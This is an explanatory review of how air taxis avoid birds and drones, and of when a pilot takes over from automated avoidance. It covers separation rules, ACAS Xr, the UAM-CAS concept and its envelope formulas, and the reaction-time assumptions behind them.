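# Pilot takeover in emergency manoeuvres of partly automated low-altitude aircraft, and its effect on separation

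## Background: how low-altitude aircraft are kept apart

An air taxi is a small passenger aircraft for short trips in and around cities. Most designs now in development are electric aircraft that take off and land vertically (eVTOL), and many automate much of the flying while a pilot sits on board or watches from the ground. Air taxis have to keep a safe distance, called separation, from everything else in the air. In some designs, the automation turns or climbs first, and if the other object keeps getting closer, the pilot takes over and makes the last manoeuvre. Pilots need a few seconds to notice an alert, understand it and move the controls, and the two objects keep approaching each other during that time. How close they get therefore depends partly on when the takeover happens and how quickly the pilot responds.

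### Traffic that no controller separates

Air traffic controllers follow airliners on radar for most of a flight and keep them set distances apart. Air taxis will cruise much lower, between about 1,000 and 4,000 feet, and helicopters routinely fly lower still. Much of that airspace is uncontrolled. In *Urban Air Traffic Management for Collision Avoidance with Non-Cooperative Airspace Users*, Panchal, Metz and colleagues expect air taxis to get their own corridors within it, but these will not keep birds out. Light aircraft in the same airspace mostly fly under visual flight rules, which make each pilot responsible for spotting and avoiding anything in the way ("see and avoid").

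Birds are the most common hazard at these heights. As many as 98% of bird strikes on aircraft happen at or below 4,500 feet, according to Panchal and colleagues. An airliner climbs through that band in a few minutes, but an air taxi stays in it for the whole trip. Most birds try to get out of the way, and they succeed most often when the aircraft is slow and easy to see or hear. An air taxi may cruise at up to 150 knots on quiet electric motors, which makes it harder for birds to avoid. The European certification rules that Panchal and colleagues reviewed required the airframe to survive a hit from one 1.0 kg bird, or from 0.45 kg birds in a flock. They did not require the aircraft to avoid birds, and they did not treat drones as a hazard.

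Hobby drones are a similar problem, though US rules generally limit recreational flyers to 400 feet above the ground. If flyers obey this limit, an air taxi should meet their drones mainly near take-off and landing. Flyers who ignore it are harder to plan for.

See and avoid has weaknesses even between large aircraft with professional crews. In January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. NPR's *FAA tightens safety rules for helicopters and planes around major airports* (2026) reports that investigators concluded the helicopter crew probably never saw the jet. They blamed the crash in part on the air traffic system's "overreliance on visual separation", in which a controller points out an aircraft and leaves the pilot to avoid it by eye. In March 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suspended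 the practice between helicopters and planes around busy airports and told controllers to keep them apart by radar. Walsh (2026), in *FAA Makes Helicopter Separation Ban Permanent*, reports that the agency made the restrictions permanent in November. They also cover powered-lift aircraft, which take off vertically and then cruise on wings, as many air taxis do. But the restrictions apply only around the busier airports, and controllers cannot direct birds in any airspace.

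### Three layers, and the distances that define them

Panchal and colleagues classify avoidance manoeuvres by when they begin. A strategic manoeuvre is a change of plan before take-off. In their example, an operator knows in advance that camera drones will be flying over a football match and routes the flight around the stadium. If one of those drones then strays into the new route, the aircraft needs a tactical manoeuvre, which begins in flight with time to spare and keeps the detour small. An emergency manoeuvre is the last chance to avoid a collision and is made without regard to route or energy use.

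The tactical layer acts earlier than the emergency layer. In 2023 NASA and the helicopter maker Sikorsky flew two helicopters toward each other off the Connecticut coast in about 60 scripted encounters. According to the journalist Keith Button, one piece of software planned new routes around conflicts three minutes or more ahead, and another intervened about one minute before the predicted collision.

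The aircraft doing the avoiding is the ownship, and anything close enough to need attention is an intruder. A cooperative intruder shares its position, usually by radio, and may coordinate its avoidance with the ownship, while a non-cooperative intruder does neither. When two airliners have collision avoidance equipment, the equipment coordinates by data link so that one climbs while the other descends. Without such a link, pilots rely on right-of-way rules. Two aircraft meeting head-on both turn right, and where paths converge, the aircraft on the right has priority. Panchal and colleagues expect drones to follow those rules but not to communicate. They expect birds to do neither, so the ownship has to avoid them without their cooperation.

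The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance between ownship and intruder during an encounter. Avoidance systems continuously predict it by extending both aircraft's paths from their current positions and speeds, so the prediction is less reliable if the intruder changes course. An approach within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically is a near midair collision (NMAC). Researchers use NMACs as a proxy for collisions because actual collisions are too rare to provide useful counts.

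The volume that avoidance should normally keep empty is much larger, and its name is "well clear". For a pilot looking out of a window this was always a matter of judgement. A remote pilot has no window, so the designers of detect and avoid (DAA) systems, which find traffic and suggest how to stay away from it, had to put numbers on it. For traffic met en route, the ownship loses well clear when three things are true at once:

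- the difference in height is less than 450 feet;
- the predicted horizontal distance at the CPA is less than 4,000 feet;
- a measure of the time remaining, called modified tau, is 35 seconds or less.

Modified tau is roughly the time until the intruder reaches the 4,000-foot circle around the ownship:

$$\tau_{mod} = \frac{r^2 - D^2}{r \, v}$$

Here $r$ is the present horizontal distance, $D$ is 4,000 feet and $v$ is the closing speed, the rate at which the distance shrinks. Within 4,000 feet, tau counts as zero. The time condition makes the protected volume grow with closing speed. For an intruder heading straight at the ownship with a closing speed of 200 feet per second (about 118 knots), tau falls to 35 seconds at a distance of about 8,800 feet. At twice that closing speed, the distance is about 15,000 feet. For an intruder slowly approaching a hovering aircraft, the time condition has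 little effect and the boundary is close to 4,000 feet.

These numbers come from conventional aviation and may not suit a city with many air taxis. *Corridor Design and Separation Definition in Advanced Air Mobility* (Vinogradov, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reviews 62 papers on air taxi operations, selected from 2,039, and only about a quarter of the 62 deal with separation distances. Researchers often use the standards for commercial and general aviation, but according to the review, those distances may be too cautious for dense air taxi traffic.

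### TCAS II, ACAS X and the version for rotorcraft

Airliners carry TCAS II, the second version of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, as a last safeguard against collision. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft (radio devices that reply with identity and height) and predicts where each will pass. If one seems likely to come too close, the pilot first hears a traffic advisory, "Traffic, Traffic", which is a prompt to look for the other aircraft and get ready to manoeuvre. If the threat persists, the system issues a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction to make a specific manoeuvre, which the pilot must follow at once. A DAA alert comes earlier than an RA and lets the pilot choose the manoeuvre, using a display that marks the headings and heights at which the aircraft would lose well clear.

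US and European studies found that systems like TCAS II cut the risk of midair collision by at least a factor of three, according to the scope text of the standard for its successor, reproduced by GlobalSpec. That benefit doesn't carry over easily to an air taxi. TCAS II depends on transponders, so it gives no warning of a bird. Rorie, Smith and colleagues point out in *Assessing Helicopter Pilots’ Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Performance* that it also has blind spots directly above and below the aircraft, which are a minor matter for an airliner but a serious one for an aircraft that moves vertically. TCAS II stops issuing resolution advisories below 1,000 feet above the ground.

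The successor to TCAS II is a family of systems called ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X). Instead of following hard-coded rules as TCAS II does, ACAS X weighs the ways an encounter could develop and chooses the action with the best expected outcome. This should reduce unnecessary alerts and improve the response to aircraft that manoeuvre unexpectedly. ACAS Xa is for airliners, ACAS Xu for large uncrewed aircraft, and ACAS Xr for helicopters and eVTOL aircraft.

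The new logic, ACAS Xa, still gives no RA below 900 feet on approach or 1,100 feet on departure. Rorie and Sadler (2026), in *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, asked 12 pilots about a proposal to lower those limits to 500 and 400 feet. According to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*, the FAA's programme manager told a hearing that neither TCAS nor ACAS Xa, with their present limits, would have given more than a traffic alert before the Washington collision. In a simulation of the accident, however, an ACAS Xr prototype on the helicopter gave its crew a traffic advisory 73 seconds before impact.

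ACAS Xr differs from TCAS II in both where it works and what it can command. It can tell the pilot to turn, to climb or descend, or to turn while climbing or descending. It can also combine data from several kinds of sensor into one track for each intruder. It has a collision avoidance configuration for a pilot on board who can also look outside, and a DAA configuration intended mainly for remote pilots.

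| | TCAS II | ACAS Xr, collision avoidance configuration | ACAS Xr, DAA configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an RA | Traffic advisory, no guidance | Traffic advisory, no guidance | DAA alerts with suggested ways to stay well clear |
| What an RA can command | Climb or descend | Climb or descend, turn, or both | Climb or descend, turn, or both |
| Near the ground | No RAs below 1,000 feet | No "descend" RAs below 750 feet | Logic treats the ground as another intruder |
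| Near an airport or vertiport | No special setting | Pilot switches RAs off by hand | Vertical RAs only, smaller well clear volume |

The standard for ACAS Xr was still unfinished in mid-2026. RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe are writing it together. RTCA's *Draft minutes for Joint SC147/WG75 108th Plenary meeting on 12 June 2025* (2025) attributes the slow progress to substantial changes, including new display symbols and limits on RAs close to terrain, and gives June 2026 as the date for the final text. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026) opened the draft for comment from 23 March to 4 May, but a June status report from the FAA (2026) still lists the standard as in progress, along with the two FAA documents that are meant to build on it. In June, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-355* (2026) also opened a companion draft for comment, covering the surveillance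 equipment that would supply ACAS Xr with data.

Equipment for uncrewed aircraft is further along. In February 2026 the FAA (2026) signed a technical standard order that sets the standard against which manufacturers seek approval for DAA systems, including ACAS Xu. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), which the House passed in April, has one section on the height limits in ACAS Xa and another on collision avoidance for rotorcraft.

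### Who comes last

TCAS II selects the manoeuvre, and the pilot normally flies it. Once automation can also fly the manoeuvre, designers have to decide whether the pilot or the automation makes the final attempt to avoid a collision.

In the concept proposed by Panchal and colleagues, three nested envelopes surround the aircraft. The automation begins a tactical manoeuvre when an intruder enters the outermost envelope, and the pilot takes over if the intruder reaches the next one in. They give the pilot control at that point because existing autonomous systems may not cope with an intruder that keeps changing speed and direction, while a human can still make sense of a confused situation. This is an engineering judgement about the systems of the time, and it will weaken as automation improves.

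In the opposite arrangement, the pilot handles the early part of the encounter, when there is time to look and think. If the pilot has not resolved the conflict by the time a resolution advisory (RA) is due, the aircraft flies the RA itself. *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR* (Smith, Rorie and colleagues, 2023) reports a NASA simulator study in which helicopter pilots tried this kind of automatic response. It also worked in flight during the Connecticut tests, where the ownship turned onto the safe heading under computer control, with a safety pilot beside the test pilot. However, the intruder in those tests was another helicopter following a script, which is much easier to avoid than a startled bird.

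Whether the pilot should act before or after the automation depends largely on how far away the intruder is while the pilot is responding. ACAS Xu allows a pilot five seconds to respond to a resolution advisory. At a closing speed of 200 feet per second, the intruder covers 1,000 feet in that time, twice the horizontal radius of a near mid-air collision. A pilot who acts first responds while the intruder is still a mile or more away, but a pilot who acts last may have little more than 1,000 feet left, and has to make up for the delay by correctly seeing or judging something that the automation got wrong.

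## Who does what: automated avoidance first, pilot takeover second

In 2022, Panchal and colleagues published the Urban Air Mobility Collision Avoidance System (UAM-CAS), a concept consisting of decision trees rather than equipment. They illustrate it with an imaginary air taxi flight from Munich airport to the city's central station, which covers 26 km in about 24 minutes. The pilot makes the decisions before take-off. In flight, the automation responds to an intruder first, and the pilot takes control if that fails.

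### The check before take-off

The pilot first checks the available information on birds and drones near the route, using bird radar (if the airport has one), the recorded airport information broadcast and official notices to pilots. If there is little bird or drone activity around the vertiport, the aircraft leaves on the direct route along the river Isar. Otherwise, the pilot waits five minutes. If the birds or drones are still there, the pilot can switch to a 30 km route via Oberschleißheim airfield, which is already in the flight plan as an alternative. If that route also looks unsuitable, the pilot waits another five minutes and then postpones the flight until later in the day.

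A five-minute wait is about a fifth of the trip, which is long for a service marketed on speed. Mossaberi, Metz and Armanini (2025), in *Evaluating UAM–Wildlife Collision Prevention Efficacy with Fast-Time Simulations*, rebuilt UAM-CAS in an air traffic simulator and cut the wait to 30 seconds to keep flights regular.

The check is also designed to let some risk through. In *Validation of Collision Detection and Avoidance Methods for Urban Air Mobility*, Panchal, Armanini and Metz (2023) simulated a version that counts any intruder within 500 metres of the vertiport as dangerous, but beyond that distance counts only those heading for the planned route. A bird farther out could still turn toward the aircraft a minute later, and the paper leaves that case to the onboard systems.

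### Detect, then avoid

In flight, the aircraft depends on its own sensors. When something enters the caution envelope, the outermost of the three volumes around the aircraft, the automation must first identify it by how it flies, how strongly it reflects radar, what it looks like on camera and how much heat it gives off. The 2023 simulation allows three seconds for this "detect phase". In the "avoid phase" that follows, the manoeuvre depends on what the automation has identified.

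- If the intruder is a bird, the aircraft descends.
- If it is a drone, the aircraft follows the right-of-way rules.
- If the automation cannot identify the object, it assumes the worst case, a bird, and the aircraft descends.

A drone coming head-on is a special case, because the manoeuvre then depends on the type of air taxi. Of the four types, the multicopter, which has rotors and no wings, and the lift-plus-cruise aircraft, which has a wing and separate propellers for hovering and forward flight, both descend. The tilt-rotor, which swivels its propellers, and the vectored-thrust aircraft, which swivels enclosed fans, turn right, as the right-of-way rules require. They do so even if the drone does not, since their turn alone should take them out of its way. This grouping is a little odd, because Panchal and colleagues say that a lift-plus-cruise aircraft in cruise flies much like an ordinary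 aeroplane, so it should be able to turn as well as a tilt-rotor can.

For each encounter in their 2023 simulation, Panchal and colleagues specified both the automated manoeuvre and the one the pilot makes if the intruder keeps approaching. The table gives the main cases for a vectored-thrust aircraft.

| Intruder | Automation, when it enters the caution envelope | Pilot, when it enters the warning envelope |
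|---|---|---|
| Drone from the right | Stops and hovers, because the drone has right of way | Turns left |
| Drone from the left | Flies on, because the air taxi has right of way | Turns right |
| Drone head-on | Turns right | Keeps going right |
| Drone ahead, flying the same way | Changes path | Increases the distance and flies parallel |
| Bird head-on | Stops, hovers and descends to 800 feet | Turns right |

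Whether the automation acts before the pilot depends on where the drone comes from. When a drone comes from the left, the automation holds course, which is correct because the right-of-way rules expect the drone to give way. If the drone doesn't, the pilot's emergency manoeuvre is the first avoiding action anyone has taken. When a drone comes head-on, the automation begins a turn and the pilot continues it.

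In early test runs, Mossaberi and colleagues found that an aircraft following the rule for birds could descend onto birds flying below it. In their version, the aircraft descends only if the bird is above it and climbs if the bird is below. During climb-out and landing, it stops and hovers at its current height, which keeps its behaviour predictable for the pilot. The 2023 simulation assumes a slow descent of 1.7 metres per second, so the aircraft drops 17 metres in ten seconds. That is easily enough to pass under a bird in level flight, but much less useful against a diving bird.

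Because the UAM-CAS rule treats every unknown object as a bird, an air taxi would stop and descend for some false alarms. *Identify Models for Advanced Air Mobility (AAM)/Urban Air Mobility (UAM) Safe Automation*, a report for the FAA by the university research alliance ASSURE (2025), warns that on-board radar is prone to false alarms from clutter, meaning echoes from things that are not traffic. Radar may also miss drones, many of which are built of carbon-fibre composites. Panchal and colleagues list false and late detections among the problems they left for later work.

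### Which advisory means what

The 2022 paper is inconsistent about the order of advisories. Panchal and colleagues put the traffic advisory before the resolution advisory (RA) when they review existing equipment, but reverse the order when they introduce their own system. In that system, an intruder entering the caution envelope triggers an RA while the automation is already manoeuvring and the pilot only watches. An intruder entering the warning envelope triggers a traffic advisory with a suggested manoeuvre, and the pilot takes over. In the Munich example, however, a traffic advisory accompanies the automated manoeuvre, which matches the conventional order.

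The conventional order is almost certainly right. Panchal and colleagues modelled their envelopes on existing collision avoidance equipment so that pilots would find them familiar, and swapping the labels would remove that familiarity. If a resolution advisory (RA) sounded at the caution envelope, a pilot trained on TCAS II might take the controls during the automated manoeuvre.

The 2023 paper has a similar slip. One sentence puts the start of the automated manoeuvre in the warning envelope, but a later one puts the pilot's takeover there. The paper's list of manoeuvres matches the decision trees, with the automated manoeuvre at the caution envelope and the pilot's takeover at the warning envelope.

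### The takeover and what comes after it

When an intruder reaches the warning envelope, UAM-CAS treats the automated manoeuvre as having failed and the pilot takes over. The pilot should assume that the intruder will follow no rules, and may exceed the aircraft's usual performance limits to get clear.

Afterwards the pilot works out how far the aircraft has strayed from its route and checks all its systems. If the aircraft is damaged or has a serious warning light, a badly degraded system or a low battery, the pilot makes an emergency landing at the nearest vertiport or helipad. In the 2023 version, the pilot chooses between returning to the departure point, continuing to the destination and diverting to Oberschleißheim, based on the distance to each and the state of the aircraft. The simulation leaves out landings in a field or park, which a real pilot might also have to make.

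Hovering uses more battery energy than flying forward, and several of the automated manoeuvres end in a hover. A pilot who takes over after a long hover may therefore be able to reach fewer places. For remotely piloted air taxis, ASSURE recommends software that helps with the return to the route after an avoidance manoeuvre. For aircraft that have lost their radio link, it recommends that the software also check that enough power remains. With UAM-CAS, the pilot has to do both, at what is likely to be the busiest moment of the flight.

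### Why give the emergency to a person?

Panchal and colleagues give two reasons for pilot takeover. They doubted that the automation of 2022 could cope with an erratic intruder, and air taxis lacked sensors good enough to detect one. They accepted automation for the earlier manoeuvre because there is more time and the rules are simple.

Neogi, Graydon and colleagues give a broader argument behind the first reason in the NASA paper *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*. They point out that designers cannot foresee every hazard, and that aviation has so far relied mainly on people to deal with the rest. They cite an FAA working group's review of major incidents in which pilots had prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55% of these incidents, and in more than 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction,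 so the pilots had to work out what to do themselves.

The review is evidence that pilots can improvise, but weaker evidence for relying on them as a backup to automated avoidance. It counted successes, so it cannot show how often pilots in similar trouble failed. It also dealt with malfunctions, which may leave a crew minutes to think, whereas a bird inside the warning envelope leaves seconds.

Poor sensors are also not much of a reason to prefer the pilot. If the sensors cannot track the intruder well enough for the automation, they cannot show it well on the pilot's display. The pilot may spot something the sensors missed or misread, such as a second drone behind the first, but a small drone or a bird is hard to pick out from a moving cockpit. UAM-CAS also gives the pilot a suggested manoeuvre at the moment of takeover, and this design needs an explanation of why software that is not good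 enough to fly the emergency manoeuvre is good enough to recommend one. A pilot who follows the suggestion adds a delay and no judgement, while one who rejects it must very quickly form a better picture of the situation than the software has.

Because the pilot takes over last, the pilot also gets the worst cases. The automation handles the slow, predictable intruders, and the rest reach the pilot late and close. Neogi and colleagues say that to step in, a pilot needs enough time, enough awareness of the situation, and skills that have not faded. UAM-CAS makes all three harder to maintain.

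Panchal and colleagues allowed 12.5 seconds for the pilot to react. Mossaberi and colleagues cut this to 5 seconds, reasoning that the pilot would already have been warned when the intruder crossed the caution envelope.

That makes awareness crucial, and awareness depends on what the pilot was doing during the automated manoeuvre. In UAM-CAS, the pilot is watching. Neogi and colleagues note that a 1951 report on air traffic control, often quoted as proof that people are bad at monitoring, found that they are bad at *passive* monitoring. They warn against giving the machine every task it does well, because the person may then not know enough about the situation to step in. They say this "sets the human up for failure". An alert at the caution envelope helps, but it does not give the pilot anything to do.

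As automation improves, pilots fly fewer emergencies and gradually have less practice when one occurs. Simulator training could make up for some of the lost practice.

The aircraft may also be badly placed to escape quickly. After the automated response to a bird, or to a drone from the right, it is hovering, so the pilot has to build up speed from a standstill.

### An emergency manoeuvre that always works

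The 2022 concept does not cover what happens if the pilot fails to resolve the conflict. Panchal and colleagues expect the emergency manoeuvre to always end the conflict. They also consider only one intruder per flight, for simplicity, although birds often fly in flocks.

Later work has not tested the assumption with real pilots. The 2023 simulation used the scripted pilot inputs in the table above. In one of its encounters a bird hits the aircraft despite both manoeuvres, so its designers clearly knew that the pilot could fail. Mossaberi and colleagues found human intervention too hard to model. If a bird entered the warning envelope soon after the aircraft had resumed its route, they counted the pilot's manoeuvre as a success, deleted the aircraft and started the next flight. In all other cases they left the pilot out. They explain that assuming success in every case would have reduced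 collisions to zero, because no bird could have reached the aircraft.

Any automation looks safe if the pilot behind it is assumed to be perfect, even automation that does nothing. Real pilots don't always follow even clear instructions. ASSURE cites a 2023 simulator study by Rorie and colleagues in which pilots did not fully comply with resolution advisories 10 to 18% of the time in every condition but one. The exception was a hovering scenario where the system told them to descend close to the ground, and there the rate was 40%. Some of those pilots may have been right to refuse, but a safety case still cannot assume that pilots will fly every manoeuvre the system tells them to.

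Panchal and colleagues expected automated avoidance to have trouble with erratic birds, and in 2025 a simple rule-based system still could not handle them. Mossaberi and colleagues had to exclude radar readings of birds moving faster than 20 metres per second horizontally or 5 vertically, because their system overreacted to them or reacted wrongly. They blame the system's manoeuvres, which consist of stopping and moving up or down, and suggest steering around the bird's predicted path instead. That change would improve the algorithm without requiring a person to intervene.

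Panchal and colleagues identified a real weakness in the automation, but they did not show that a pilot with a few seconds to act would do better. Certification would require more evidence. Safety analysts have to describe how they expect a crew to respond to each failure, and according to Neogi and colleagues, people in the field accept that crews do not always react as designers anticipate. After the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, aviation authorities asked the standards body SAE to address this in its guidance. UAM-CAS divides the work in a new way and has no service history, so the evidence would have to come from new studies, for example with pilots in simulators. Mossaberi and colleagues suggest the same for what happens inside the warning envelope.

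### What the law expects of the pilot

Under US law, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation and is "the final authority" on it (section 91.3 of the federal aviation regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, in eCFR, the government's online edition). In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general operating rules as far as the emergency requires, and the FAA can ask for a written report afterwards. The pilots' association AOPA compares this authority to that of a ship's captain in the days of sail, and adds that the responsibility comes with it.

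These rules apply to eVTOL aircraft that cruise on wings. The FAA's special rule for such aircraft, eCFR's *Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 120* (2024), keeps the general operating rules in force for their pilots unless it states otherwise, and runs until January 2035. The pilot in command may well be alone, with nobody else to watch the sky while they monitor the automation. The FAA's *Integration of Powered-Lift*, which summarises the same 2024 rulemaking, provides for training pilots on aircraft with one set of controls and one pilot station.

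The European Union has similar rules. Under Implementing Regulation 923/2012, its common rules of the air, the pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft and is responsible for its operation, whether or not they are handling the controls. The pilot also remains responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision, including manoeuvres based on an RA. In 2024 the EU amended its rules to cover crewed aircraft that take off and land vertically.

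Neither system requires an arrangement like UAM-CAS. According to ASSURE, the first US air taxis with a pilot on board will rely on see and avoid, as helicopters do now, and equipment to detect traffic and suggest manoeuvres will be optional. The pilot on those flights may therefore make both the initial and the final avoidance manoeuvres. The equipment becomes necessary when the pilot moves to the ground.

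Final authority also does not require the pilot to fly the last manoeuvre by hand. An aircraft could fly it automatically and still leave the pilot responsible, so long as the pilot could overrule it. The law therefore supports the UAM-CAS handover less than it might seem to. It does bear on the automated phase, because while the automation is avoiding a bird, the pilot is legally responsible for a manoeuvre that, under the concept, they are meant to leave alone. Neogi and colleagues describe this kind of mismatch, in which one party carries out a task and another answers for the result, which obliges the responsible party to monitor the work.

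Panchal and colleagues define "autonomous" as a mode in which no human can interfere, even during a conflict. Taken literally, this means a pilot who saw the aircraft sinking toward a second bird could not stop it until the intruder crossed the warning envelope. That is hard to reconcile with the pilot's final authority, so a certified version would probably need to let the pilot take over at any point.

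## How the takeover distance is calculated, and what each second of delay costs

The distance an intruder covers while the pilot responds is the response time multiplied by the closing speed. Panchal and colleagues used that product to size the envelopes of their collision avoidance system, UAM-CAS. The takeover distance therefore depends heavily on the pilot's assumed response time, which was 12.5 seconds in 2022 and 5 seconds in 2025.

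### The 2022 formulas

The three envelopes have these horizontal radii:

$$E_1 = 3L + V \times 1\ \text{s}$$

$$E_2 = E_1 + V \times 12.5\ \text{s}$$

$$E_3 = E_2 + V \times 15.5\ \text{s}$$

Here $L$ is the aircraft's wingspan or, for a multicopter, the diameter of its rotor plane, and $V$ is the closing speed. Panchal and colleagues take $V$ to be the aircraft's cruise speed plus 20 metres per second, as if a bird or drone were flying straight at it. $E_1$ is the collision envelope, $E_2$ is the warning envelope, which is also the takeover distance, and $E_3$ is the caution envelope.

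The term $3L$ comes from the geometry of a head-on encounter. If the aircraft moves sideways by half a wingspan, its nose is clear but its outermost propellers may not be, so Panchal and colleagues ask for a full wingspan. One wingspan of room on each side, plus the aircraft itself, gives a zone three wingspans wide. Using that width as a radius adds a few tens of metres of margin. The extra second of closing speed allows for delay in the control actuators. The 12.5 seconds cover the pilot's detection, choice and execution of a manoeuvre. The 15.5 seconds are the automation's "observation time", in which it identifies the intruder and starts to avoid it.

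The vectored-thrust aircraft is 14 metres wide and cruises at 77.84 metres per second (about 151 knots), with a closing speed of 97.84 metres per second. Its collision envelope is 42 + 98 = 140 metres. Another 12.5 seconds of closing adds 1,223 metres, which puts the takeover at 1,363 metres, and a further 15.5 seconds puts the caution envelope at 2,879 metres. The multicopter is 12 metres wide and has a closing speed of 50.58 metres per second, so the corresponding distances are 87, 719 and 1,503 metres.

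| Aircraft type | Closing speed (m/s) | Collision envelope (m) | Warning envelope: pilot takes over (m) | Caution envelope: automation acts (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multicopter | 50.58 | 87 | 719 | 1,503 |
| Lift-plus-cruise | 86.99 | 129 | 1,216 | 2,565 |
| Vectored thrust | 97.84 | 140 | 1,363 | 2,879 |
| Tilt-rotor | 112.29 | 154 | 1,558 | 3,298 |

Speed accounts for almost all the difference in takeover distance between the aircraft types. The distance is $3L + 13.5V$, where $L$ is width and $V$ is speed, and the $3L$ term contributes only 36 to 42 metres. By Panchal and colleagues' own figures, the multicopter's caution envelope is much smaller than only the tilt-rotor's warning envelope, although they write that it is much smaller than the warning envelopes of all three other types.

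The paper is also inconsistent about speed. Its text multiplies the response times by cruise speed, while its results table uses closing speed, which is better. With cruise speed alone, the vectored-thrust aircraft's takeover distance would be 1,093 metres. The aircraft and a head-on bird would close that distance in 11.2 seconds, less than the pilot's 12.5-second response time. The tilt-rotor's speed also seems to contain a typing error, since 92.29 metres per second is 332 kilometres per hour and the paper elsewhere gives 322. Correcting it would shorten the caution envelope by about 80 metres.

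The vertical dimensions are calculated the same way, with much lower speeds. Panchal and colleagues assume that the ownship climbs or descends at 1.7 metres per second and that the intruder descends at 4 metres per second. They attribute the first figure to a video of a Lilium test flight and apply it to all four aircraft types. The envelopes then reach 13, 84 and 173 metres above or below the aircraft. The automation is therefore responsible for a bird 100 metres overhead, and the pilot takes over by the time it is at 80 metres.

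### Where the 12.5 seconds come from

Panchal and colleagues cite the FAA's *Pilots’ Role in Collision Avoidance* (2016), an advisory circular on how pilots should look out for other traffic. Its table gives the average person's reaction time as 12.5 seconds, divided into six steps. The circular's 2022 replacement keeps the table and cites a Canadian accident report as its source.

In 1999, a two-seat Aircoupe and a Cessna 152 on a training flight collided over Cloverdale, British Columbia, killing all four people on board. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A99P0168*, neither pilot saw the other aircraft in time. To explain why, the investigators reproduced figures that the US Naval Aviation Safety Center had released for pilots facing a possible midair collision. They call the times typical but do not describe how the Navy obtained them.

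| Step | Seconds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| See an object | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Recognise it as an aircraft | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Become aware of the collision course | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| Decide to turn left or right | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| Move the controls | 0.4 | 10.5 |
| Aircraft responds | 2.0 | 12.5 |

The 12.5-second figure applies to a pilot who has had no warning, spots another aeroplane through the windscreen and has to work out alone what it is doing. With UAM-CAS, the system has already detected the intruder, judged it a threat and sounded an alert, which covers the steps that take up the first 6.1 seconds. The pilot still has to choose a manoeuvre, move the controls and wait for the aircraft to respond, which takes 6.4 seconds. A pilot who follows the system's suggestion could also skip most of the decision, leaving about 2.4 seconds plus the time needed to notice the alert and read the display.

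The last two seconds depend on the aircraft, and values from a light aeroplane or naval jet may not hold for an eVTOL aircraft in cruise. They also overlap with the one second that Panchal and colleagues add to the collision envelope for actuator delay. Counting some of the lag twice lengthens the takeover distance by at most 98 metres for the vectored-thrust aircraft.

On the other hand, 12.5 seconds may be too short for a pilot who relies on their eyes, because the count starts only when they see the object. The Canadian investigators examined the case of two light aircraft closing at 180 knots. Forty seconds before impact, each aircraft fills only about a quarter of a degree of the other pilot's view, and the investigators considered it almost impossible to detect until about five seconds before impact. A bird one metre across fills a quarter of a degree at about 230 metres, which is 2.3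 seconds away at the vectored-thrust aircraft's closing speed. At the takeover distance of 1,363 metres, the pilot is very unlikely to see the bird and must act on what the display shows.

The 2016 circular uses the figure to argue against relying on a pilot's eyes. It warns that a small or fast object, particularly a small drone, could be a serious threat without some other means of detection, because a person would take too long to react. Panchal and colleagues provide another means of detection but still use the reaction time of a pilot without one.

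The source of the automation's 15.5 seconds is less clear. Panchal and colleagues cite the same circular for it, but the number does not appear in the FAA's table. Their 2023 simulation gave the automation three seconds to identify an intruder, so they may have added those three seconds to the 12.5-second human reaction time. If so, the automation's figure includes a delay that applies only to a human pilot.

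The 2022 paper defines observation time as the whole period from the intruder's entry into the caution envelope to the triggering of the avoidance manoeuvre. But the 15.5 seconds allowed for it is exactly how long a head-on intruder takes to cross from the caution envelope to the warning envelope. Automation that used the full allowance would therefore begin its manoeuvre only as the pilot took over, so nothing would yet have been done to avoid the intruder. If identification takes three seconds, as in the 2023 simulation, the automated manoeuvre has 12.5 seconds to work.

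### The 2025 revision

When they rebuilt UAM-CAS to test it against radar recordings of real birds, Mossaberi and colleagues changed all three terms. They set both the pilot's and the automation's time to 5 seconds and reduced the collision envelope to a single aircraft width:

$$E_1 = L, \qquad E_2 = E_1 + V \times 5\ \text{s}, \qquad E_3 = E_2 + V \times 5\ \text{s}$$

At the closing speed of 97.84 metres per second, the takeover distance falls from 1,363 metres to about 503, and the caution envelope falls from 2,879 metres to about 992. For the multicopter, the takeover distance falls from 719 metres to about 265. The 2025 study used lower speeds. Its vectored-thrust aircraft cruises at 134 knots (69 metres per second), and the pilot would take over about 459 metres from a bird flying at 20 metres per second.

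The automation's time was cut because early test runs with the old value, which Mossaberi and colleagues give as 15 seconds, produced many avoidance manoeuvres that were probably unnecessary. The reason given for cutting the pilot's time was that the pilot gets an early warning at the caution envelope. They add that both cuts agree with an earlier study of small drones by Peinecke and colleagues, in which automated systems removed the pilot's delay. That study supports the first cut much better than the second, because the warning envelope exists to give a human time to respond, so the pilot's delay remains.

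Five seconds is still a defensible figure for a pilot who is ready. It lies between the 2.4 seconds that remain if the pilot follows a suggestion and the 6.4 that remain if the pilot makes the decision. Smith and colleagues report that the logic of ACAS Xr, the collision avoidance system for helicopters and eVTOL aircraft, also assumes a response to a resolution advisory (RA) within five seconds. However, ACAS Xr issues the RA early enough to leave roughly 25 seconds after those five, while the revised UAM-CAS leaves almost none.

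Mossaberi and colleagues had a practical reason to shrink the collision envelope. They counted every bird that entered it as a strike, so a radius of 140 metres would have counted many harmless passes as collisions. Shorter distances also reduce the number of takeovers. Even with the small envelopes, and with the avoidance logic switched off, birds entered the warning envelope 30,413 times in their simulations and struck the aircraft 412 times, or about once in every 74 entries. Larger envelopes would have led to even more takeovers for birds that would not have hit the aircraft.

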